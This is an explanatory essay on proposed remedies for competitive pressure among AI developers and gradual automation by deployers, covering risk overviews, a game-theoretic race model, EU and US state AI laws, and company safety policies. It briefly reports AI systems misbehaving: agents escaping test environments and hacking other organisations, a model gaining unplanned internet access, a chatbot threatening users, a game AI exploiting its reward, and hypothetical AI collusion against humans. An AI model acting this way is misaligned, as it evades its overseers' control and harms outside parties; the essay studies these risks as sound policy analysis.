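# Remedies for competitive pressure and gradual automation in the AI risk overviews of 2023–2024

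## The two pressures and the remedies proposed against them

Overviews of catastrophic AI risk survey the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting damage to whole societies and the measures that might prevent it. Several appeared in 2023 and 2024. Much of what they cover involves a culprit or a fault, such as a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, a stolen model, or an AI system that deceives the people running it. They also describe a loss of human control that happens without any attack. Companies, ministries and armies hand over work and decisions to AI systems a little at a time. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, but after some years people can no longer take the work back. In these accounts, the main cause is competition, because an organisation that keeps people in charge, or spends longer on safety, loses ground to one that does not.

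Laws, lawsuits and treaties act on a company, state or person that can be ordered to do something or made to pay. It is much less clear that they can act on a pressure that comes from thousands of ordinary business decisions, so remedies for it are hard to design.

### Two kinds of competition

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the heading "AI race" for two kinds of competition. One is between AI developers. Testing takes time and the first to release wins customers, so a careful developer gives careless rivals an advantage. The paper's example is Microsoft, whose chief executive announced that a race was starting when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023. Within weeks, the product's chatbot had threatened users. Another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that worrying about things that could be fixed later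 would be an "absolutely fatal error". The paper also argues that good intentions offer little protection against this pressure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital and compete with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which eventually accepted that it also needed to sell products.

The other kind of competition is between deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, such as banks, hospitals and ministries. They are tempted to replace people with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while everyone else industrialises. In their story "Autonomous Economy", people first let AI systems draft their emails. The systems do this well, so people give them more tasks and supervise them less. Some companies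 automate whole departments, and their rivals follow to keep up. Business then moves too fast for people to follow, so they hand over still more. Eventually people have little reason to learn anything, and they lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this enfeeblement.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make the same point in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a short consensus paper by 25 researchers in *Science*: AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". They add that companies, governments and militaries may have to cut back on expensive human checking of AI decisions or lose to competitors who do.

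The two pressures are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Better testing helps when a hurried developer would otherwise ship a bad product. In the early stages of "Autonomous Economy", however, people delegate to AI systems because the products are good. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects companies to begin with careful checks and then drop them for efficiency once months or years have passed without a correction. If that is right, safer models would speed up the replacement of people, because deployers delegate more to systems they have learned to trust.

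States face both pressures at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that could end in extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If automating removes the danger of defeat altogether, a leader who weighs only expected losses will automate whenever defeat seems more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). People who believe they are fighting for survival may well rate defeat worse than that. The figures are invented, but they show how someone can see the danger clearly and go ahead anyway. In the overview's story about automated warfare, the leaders would all prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

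*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue that sorts risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 subdomains, does separate the two pressures. Its entry for "competitive dynamics" covers AI developers and "state-like actors". Organisations that give up control to stay competitive appear under loss of human agency, in the same passage as people who let an AI decide what they eat. Readers who look up competition will therefore miss the organisations that deploy AI.

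### Who proposed what

Hendrycks and colleagues propose six measures to counter the AI race: safety regulation, data documentation, human oversight of AI decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models). The other overviews propose some of the same measures and add others. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide AI risks, want one or more institutions to oversee the automated economy as a whole.

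| Remedy | Proposed by | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety rules | Hendrycks and colleagues; Hendrycks; Bengio and colleagues; Critch and Russell | Mainly developers |
| Data documentation | Hendrycks and colleagues | Mainly developers |
| Human oversight, limits on AI autonomy | Hendrycks and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues | Deployers, including armed forces |
| AI for cyberdefence | Hendrycks and colleagues; Hendrycks | Anyone who runs a network |
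| International coordination | Hendrycks and colleagues; Hendrycks; Bengio and colleagues | States |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | States |
| Legal liability | Hendrycks and colleagues, under malicious use; Bengio and colleagues | Developers |
| A body to watch the automated economy | Critch and Russell | A new institution, with companies reporting to it |
| AI motivations, internal constraints, cooperating AI systems | Hendrycks | Developers |

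Data documentation, one of the more modest remedies, would require companies to justify and report the sources of their data and record how they collected, used and maintained each dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the use of hateful or personal material adds to the frenzied pace of development. A duty to document might therefore slow developers a little, and it would make them easier to hold to account. It would do almost nothing to restrain deployers, because a bank could still replace its loan officers with a model trained on perfectly documented data.

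AI for cyberdefence means using machine learning to spot intruders, malicious programs or software that behaves oddly, so that attacks succeed less often. Hendrycks adds that better defences make aggression less worthwhile. The measure doesn't depend on enforcement, since each network owner has a selfish reason to adopt it. But it is also a form of automation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks without human involvement, and that might one day have struck back on its own. Faster defence removes one motive for war but also creates another task that people are too slow to do, and the overview does not say how to get the benefit without handing that task to machines.

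Hendrycks and colleagues oddly place liability in their chapter on malicious use, beside biosecurity and restricted access to dangerous models, rather than among the measures against the race. They argue that companies should be legally responsible for what their AI systems do, perhaps under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one has caused even without fault. Prices would then come closer to reflecting externalities, the costs that a company's choices impose on other people. The chapter on the race also discusses externalities, but it proposes public control because private actors may never adequately account for the risks.

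The placement matters because a lawsuit needs a victim, an injury, and a model that somebody built. Misuse usually involves all three. So does rushing an unsafe product to market, so the overview could well have listed liability as a remedy for that part of the race. Ford, for example, hurried its Pinto through design in the face of foreign competition, and a jury found the company liable after the car's fuel tank exploded in rear collisions. Gradual replacement of staff may involve none of the three. If a thousand firms each automate one department and a country slowly loses the know-how to do the work itself, a plaintiff would still have to prove that a particular defendant caused the harm, even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault.

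### Changing the AI systems themselves

Hendrycks applies Darwin's theory of natural selection to AI. Selection works wherever things vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many kinds, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Some of the features that spread will be unwelcome. For example, a system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes do better in the market. Hendrycks therefore looks for measures that change which features succeed, starting with the design of the AI systems themselves.

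The first place to intervene is the objective, the goal that training rewards. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates for several moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true, and acts on the outcome of their bargaining. If someone gave utilitarianism a 40 percent chance and two rival theories 30 percent each, the delegates would be divided in those proportions. This guards against a system that takes one theory to extremes, but not against a loophole in the objective. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI in a boat-racing game that scored highest by circling the same three targets and never finishing the course. Even without a loophole, AI systems could leave people enfeebled by succeeding at being helpful.

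Another approach is to constrain an AI's actions. An "artificial conscience" is a separate module that examines the actions an AI might take and blocks the immoral ones. Hendrycks also proposes requiring AIs to be honest and developing tools to inspect a neural network's inner workings, possibly by using other networks to inspect it. He notes that selection pushes against any constraint that reduces performance. For example, an AI that must report its beliefs honestly might come to believe, wrongly, that its plan is harmless.

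The last remedies are institutional, and the most unusual is an "AI Leviathan", a league of AI systems that also includes people and would unite against any single system trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks takes the model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described how human groups unite against would-be tyrants. The league would be useless if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against humans, who would by then have little to offer them in return. Hendrycks admits both problems and defends the remedies together as layers of protection, each with different weaknesses.

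On diffuse competition, the paper's most useful point is Hendrycks's concession that steering one AI agent "is not the same as steering the system". Fish stocks can disappear even when every fisher wants them to stay healthy. Similarly, a market of honest AI systems with consciences could replace people as thoroughly as a market of rogue systems, and perhaps with less resistance. If a conscience slows a product down, a developer that adopts it alone loses sales, so the measure depends on a rule or agreement that makes every developer adopt it. Hendrycks's closing advice reflects this need for cooperation. He recommends safety research, several decades without rights for AI systems, not building systems that can suffer, and cooperation between companies and states to "extinguish competitive pressures". The paper leaves mostly open how to achieve that last goal.

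### Actors and pressures

Critch and Russell give the clearest way to tell the two situations apart, a decision tree that sorts society-wide harms. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, further questions about what the group expected and intended lead to five types of risk, from an impact that was bigger than expected to weapons built by a state. If not, the harm belongs to "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, which no single firm caused. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

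A discrete actor is an identifiable company, state, person or AI system that others can order, sue or bargain with. A diffuse pressure comes from the ordinary choices of many parties, none of which is solely responsible. The developer race is nearer the discrete end because, although no single developer created it, there are few developers at the frontier and every release has an owner. Deployers' replacement of people with AI is more diffuse.

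For this purpose, the tree's opening question should cover who deployed the technology as well as who created it. If a single company builds the model that ten thousand firms use to replace their managers, the current wording puts the case on the branch for discrete actors because the technology has a unified creator, even though the harm comes from what the ten thousand firms do together. Critch and Russell refer to responsibility for creation or deployment in their discussion, though not in their diagram.

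Most later work on remedies has focused on discrete actors. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. Testing and auditing was the largest group, with 127 measures, followed by risk management with 125. The frameworks concentrated on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems and paid less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. The paper lists competitive dynamics as a topic for future research, one of several conditions that might explain why a measure works in one organisation and fails in another. It selected widely discussed documents rather than searching systematically, so the counts show which measures received prominent attention, not how well they work.

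### Four questions for any remedy

The difference between an actor and a pressure turns into four practical questions.

- *Can a lawmaker name in advance those who must obey?* With frontier developers this is easy. Bengio and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and an official could list the owners on one page. Deployers may include nearly every employer in a country. A rule can still pick out a class of them, such as hospitals, but somebody has to be able to draw up the list.

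- *Does it bind all competitors at once?* If it binds only some, the others take their business. Critch and Russell make this point about the data protection laws of the European Union and California, which, unless other places adopt similar rules, may decide where harmful algorithms run and not whether they run.

- *Does it lower the gain from handing over one more decision?* Deployers automate task by task. A remedy that makes the AI safer but leaves it cheaper and faster than the employee has not touched the reason for replacing the employee.

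- *Does it still work when nobody broke a rule and nobody can trace a harm?* This is less hopeless than it sounds. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, where the amount in any one meal is too small to notice and the damage builds up over years. Food regulation deals with it by acting before anyone falls ill. A remedy that waits for an injured party would have to wait a long time.

A remedy can be worth having even if it fails on some of these questions. A rule that doesn't reduce the gain from automation may still do everything it is meant to do about the race between developers. A remedy aimed at deployers is most likely to fail on the third question, even if it looks strong on paper.

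### Does competition set the pace?

All of this assumes that competition moves decisions from people to machines at a worrying rate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the main reason to doubt it. They take AI to be transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but the drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance all slow change. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal"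 technologies.

If they are right, the comparison with manual looms exaggerates how quickly a cautious company fails, and governments have longer to act than the overviews suggested. Adoption figures do not settle whether they are right. Saeri and colleagues cite one survey in which the share of organisations using AI in at least one business function rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 80 percent in 2024, and another in which adoption of AI agents tripled from 11 to 33 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025. This growth is fast, but a company can use AI in one function without letting it make important decisions, so both surveys are compatible with slow change in who is in charge.

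The objection is also more about the speed of automation than its direction. A loss of control that builds up over decades is still a loss of control, and competition can weaken some of the things that slow automation, because inertia costs firms money and professional norms erode when rivals ignore them. Kapoor and colleagues want some of these constraints loosened. They call for faster drug testing and criticise the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Any remedy that slows every handover alike therefore has a drawback, because it will leave people making some decisions that machines would make better.

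## Common safety rules for AI developers

A developer that tests carefully can fall behind rivals that skip the tests. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would remove this disadvantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for safety regulation on this effect. They add that although regulation does not itself produce safer techniques, a company that cannot sell a model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to develop them.

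They also say the rules should come before a catastrophe, unlike those in aviation, which are commonly said to be "written in blood". Regulators should have independent staff and not rely on any one source of expertise, such as the large companies. The rules should also favour companies with higher safety standards, not those with more money and better attorneys. A large company may be able to comply with a complicated rule by hiring a few more lawyers, while a small one may have to give up its product, so a common standard that removes one unfair advantage can create another for large companies.

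Bengio and colleagues are more specific about what the standard should contain. They want developers to carry the burden of proof and make a safety case, as manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices do. Their reason is that a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that does not do it in a test may still do it in a slightly different setting or after further training. A safety case is a structured argument, with falsifiable claims and evidence, that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and shows that the system will not cross certain red lines. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts and auditors to check the argument.

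Much of their plan relies on strict requirements that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about the speed of progress can still agree on such a rule, because those who expect little progress also expect the rule to impose little burden. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, halt it, or restrict the systems' autonomy in key roles in society.

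Until such laws exist, Bengio and colleagues ask the major companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the measures a company will take if it finds a particular dangerous capability in its models. Regulators would then use the best commitments to guide standards for all companies, so what one careful company promises could eventually be required of its competitors.

### When a common rule helps

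The argument for a common rule assumes that caution is a disadvantage and that all competitors would be better off if all were careful. These assumptions don't both hold in every race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* to find out when they do.

In the model, two developers race to finish *W* rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*. Each round also brings in a smaller income, *b*, which they share in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost, *c*, in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but in any round it may get caught and lose that round's income. It also faces a probability, *p*, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

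One of the paper's settings has 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. The chance of getting caught is 50 percent in each round, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If both developers are safe, each can expect half the prize, which is worth 50 per round, plus 2 in income, minus the safety cost of 1. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. That is worth 150 per round, and its income adds about 1.2, but it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping any of this, so its expected payoff is about 60.5. The model's formulas give these payoffs per round:

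| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each gets 30.6, whereas each would get 51 if both were safe. A rule that keeps both safe therefore makes both better off.

Han and colleagues then imagine a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more, and work out which behaviour spreads. When the prize is close and large, the result depends only on the speed advantage and the risk of disaster:

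- *Regulation is unnecessary* if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 when *s* is 1.5. Disaster is so likely that careful behaviour spreads without a rule.
- *Regulation helps* if *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 0.33 and 0.78 in this case. Developers would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. The payoffs in the table come from this range.
- *Regulation does harm* if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33. Developers earn more on average when all of them rush, so a rule that slows them down reduces the total.

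With five teams in the race, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins. The case for a common rule therefore gets stronger as more companies join.

At a risk of 60 percent, cutting corners against a careful rival raises a developer's payoff by 9.5 per round, nearly a fifth of what it would earn by being careful, so a penalty must take away at least that much to deter it. When the risk is between about 67 and 78 percent, a developer does better by being careful as long as its rival is careful too, and cuts corners only because it fears that the rival will. In that range, a rule can work just by giving each developer good reason to trust that the others will be careful.

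Neither boundary in the model depends on the chance of getting caught, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses only one round's income, which is small compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the developer loses the income from every later round as well, and the result for a close prize stayed the same. So even a regulator that catches every offence will change little unless the penalty puts the prize at risk.

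The advice reverses when the prize is far away, because income then matters more than the prize. Some developers in the model begin safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a long race, this threat of retaliation discourages unsafe development, sometimes too much. With the same income and safety cost, and no chance of getting caught, these developers do better than unsafe ones once the risk of disaster exceeds 25 percent. But until the risk reaches 50 percent, developers would earn more on average if all of them were unsafe. In cases like this, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

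That recommendation is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also hurts a careful rival, but the losses still fall only on developers. Counting harm to everybody else would lower the risk at which safety becomes the better outcome, so a common rule would help in cases where it does harm in the model. A regulator would also have to estimate the risk of disaster and how far away the prize is, and developers themselves disagree about both.

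### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes models above an upper threshold pose "systemic risk" and gives their providers extra duties. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, but may argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This power is the closest the Act comes to the capability triggers that Bengio and colleagues want. The Commission is reviewing the upper threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

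Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that these powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters. In the race model, a ban from a large market threatens the prize as well as one round's income.

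In the United States, the binding rules come from states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act focuses on sudden disasters. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of "catastrophic risk", under which a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading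 control.

| | EU rules for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10²³ training operations as a rough guide; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
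| Duties of all covered developers | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Transparency reports; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Transparency reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Extra duties | Notify the Commission, test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Register with the state and publish a safety framework |
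| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Source | European Commission; WSGR Data Advisor | Text of the statute; Chip Dispatch for the date | Bot Mutiny; Chip Dispatch |

Unlike the proposed mechanism, the state laws let each developer set its own standard. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but does not set the level of safety that the framework must reach. The state enforces the framework, but a company that promises less has less to comply with. The EU comes closer to a common standard. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice written by independent experts, or they can propose other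 means and defend them.

The revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as large as anyone's without registering in New York or publishing a safety framework. This spares small companies some legal work, as Hendrycks and colleagues would want, but it also lets newcomers compete with lighter duties.

New York's maximum fine of $3 million is only 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that just barely counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. In the race model's example, cutting corners brought in nearly a fifth more. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the fines will do little to deter a company that thinks it is close to a very large prize. Bad publicity and damages claims may deter it more. The EU's 3 percent is also well below a fifth, so the EU's power over market access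 probably matters more than its fines.

The EU rules are getting their first serious test after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

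The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Much of the race takes place before release, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave many hurried decisions outside the rules. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service for customers, so a company cannot always avoid the duties by keeping a model in-house.

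New York's law similarly counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a hack that injures nobody would not qualify under that heading.

Independent expertise is also scarce. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). With so few people, the state will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

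Congress may still override the state laws, a step known as pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Despite both drafts, New York was still preparing to enforce its own law in November.

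The effect on the race between developers depends on the standard that replaces the state laws. A national rule that let the government block releases would bind competitors more evenly than the state laws do, and could deny developers the reward they are racing for. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would, for three years, leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

### Do rivals wear restraint down?

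Developers had written their own safety policies before these laws took effect, and some explicitly make allowances for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

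Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar clause. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. A new version in February 2026 separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the earlier commitment to pause training on its own if its safeguards were not ready.

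These clauses closely resemble the conditional players in the race model, whose threat of retaliation restrains others only in a long race. In a short race, an unsafe developer wins before retaliation can hurt it. Companies that believe powerful AI is only a few years away therefore have little reason to expect such clauses to discourage anyone.

The clauses support the overviews' claim that good intentions do not remove competitive pressure. However, the clauses only grant permissions, which a company may never use. Anthropic's revision is stronger evidence because the company withdrew a commitment. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the revision. It lets a large developer make material changes to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the changes within 30 days.

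OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence on the other side. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

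In September, OpenAI, a leading developer, paused its most valuable work for eleven days in the middle of a race. The pause followed a fault in its own systems, which it had its own reasons to fix. It would be harder to halt for several months because of a danger to other people while a rival was preparing to release. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that it would do so without a rule that also stopped the rival.

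### Deployers

All these rules target a small number of companies that officials can identify in advance, and they mostly address sudden harms such as weapons, cyberattacks and escapes from control. They therefore suit the race between developers reasonably well, but they contain little, if anything, that limits how far a bank, hospital or ministry automates.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models hardly apply to deployers. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far beyond ordinary customisation. One duty requires developers to tell businesses that build on their models what the models can do and how to integrate them. This is sensible for safety, but it also makes it easier to hand more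 tasks to AI, which may speed up automation.

The duty to assess systemic risk is more promising because it covers negative effects on society, including those from a model's use. A provider could in principle consider whether its model is helping to erode human skills across an economy. But each assessment covers only one provider's model, while the erosion comes from thousands of customers using several competing models, so each provider could truthfully report that its own product made only a small difference.

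Other parts of the AI Act apply to deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and high-risk uses such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. A ban prevents organisations from automating a decision, however cheap and accurate AI becomes. Most high-risk uses remain legal if the system meets certain requirements, including human oversight. The EU has postponed these requirements. Since August 2026, businesses that deploy certain AI systems have had transparency duties, but an employer can comply with them and still automate a whole department. The Act regulates particular uses of AI but does not limit how many tasks an organisation may automate.

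Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, cite census figures showing that AI use among US companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent in August. They describe binding rules as a patchwork that focuses on developers of the most powerful models and lags behind adoption. They also examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Managers may be aware of the pressure without disclosing it, but a regulator who relied on company disclosures would learn very little about it.

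Expert opinion also suggests that the race between developers is easier to remedy than the wider effects of automation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. With pragmatic safety measures, the estimate fell below 10 percent, while the estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 percent. These figures are averages of personal judgements. The survey also used the AI Risk Repository's category of competitive dynamics, so the lower estimate does not cover competition between deployers.

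Bengio and colleagues propose restricting the autonomy of very capable systems in key roles, which would go further than any of these laws. A government could enforce this by licensing a model only if its developer refused to supply it for certain decisions. It would then have to supervise a few developers instead of every employer in the country. But customers could look for a foreign supplier or run a freely downloadable model, and the government would still have to choose which decisions to reserve for people.

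## Human oversight of consequential decisions

Most safety rules now in force bind developers. A human oversight rule also binds the bank, hospital or ministry that uses an AI system, because it reserves certain decisions for people or gives a person the power to overturn the system's decisions. It acts more directly on deployers than any other remedy in the overviews.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems should never make important decisions entirely on their own, because people cannot see how the systems reach their answers, which are often reasonable but not highly reliable. If people stay involved in key decisions, they can prevent foreseeable errors and double-check anything irreversible, above all the launch of a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues add that everyone will have to coordinate to maintain these standards under competitive pressure, which suggests that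 one careful organisation could not do it alone.

The limits that Bengio and colleagues propose on the autonomy of very capable systems would be temporary, lasting only until adequate protections are ready.

Human oversight can serve two purposes. It can catch an AI system's mistakes, as long as a person can recognise them, and it can keep people able to make the decisions themselves. The second purpose matters even if the system is never wrong, because people lose skills when they rely on machines that work. A rule can achieve one purpose without the other. For example, a hospital that checks a small, well-chosen sample of an AI's diagnoses might catch most of the errors while its doctors forget how to diagnose.

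### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns the proposal into law in Article 14. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
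- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The abilities and powers in this list do not oblige anyone to review a particular decision before it takes effect. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the closest the Act comes to the double-check that Hendrycks and colleagues want. However, the requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings can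 deprive someone of their liberty.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A company under competitive pressure is most likely to economise on staffing, but the Article sets no number of overseers or minimum time per case, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

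The EU AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI count as high-risk. They include critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The draft wording in *Annex I*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the sorting of emergency calls, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

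A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI therefore comes under Article 14. But the list consists largely of decisions that can wrong or endanger a particular person, and much of the work that people hand over in the "Autonomous Economy" story doesn't involve such decisions. A company could fully automate its purchasing, accounts and planning without having to provide human oversight, even though a country might one day want those skills back.

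Even where the human oversight duty applies, a regulator will find it hard to tell whether a company has met it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is "effective", whether overseers recognise their own bias, or whether they understand a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, adds that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases the overseer must clear in an hour.

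### The delay to December 2027

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Its preamble cites late technical standards and guidance, member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities, and the risk that keeping the original date would significantly increase companies' costs.

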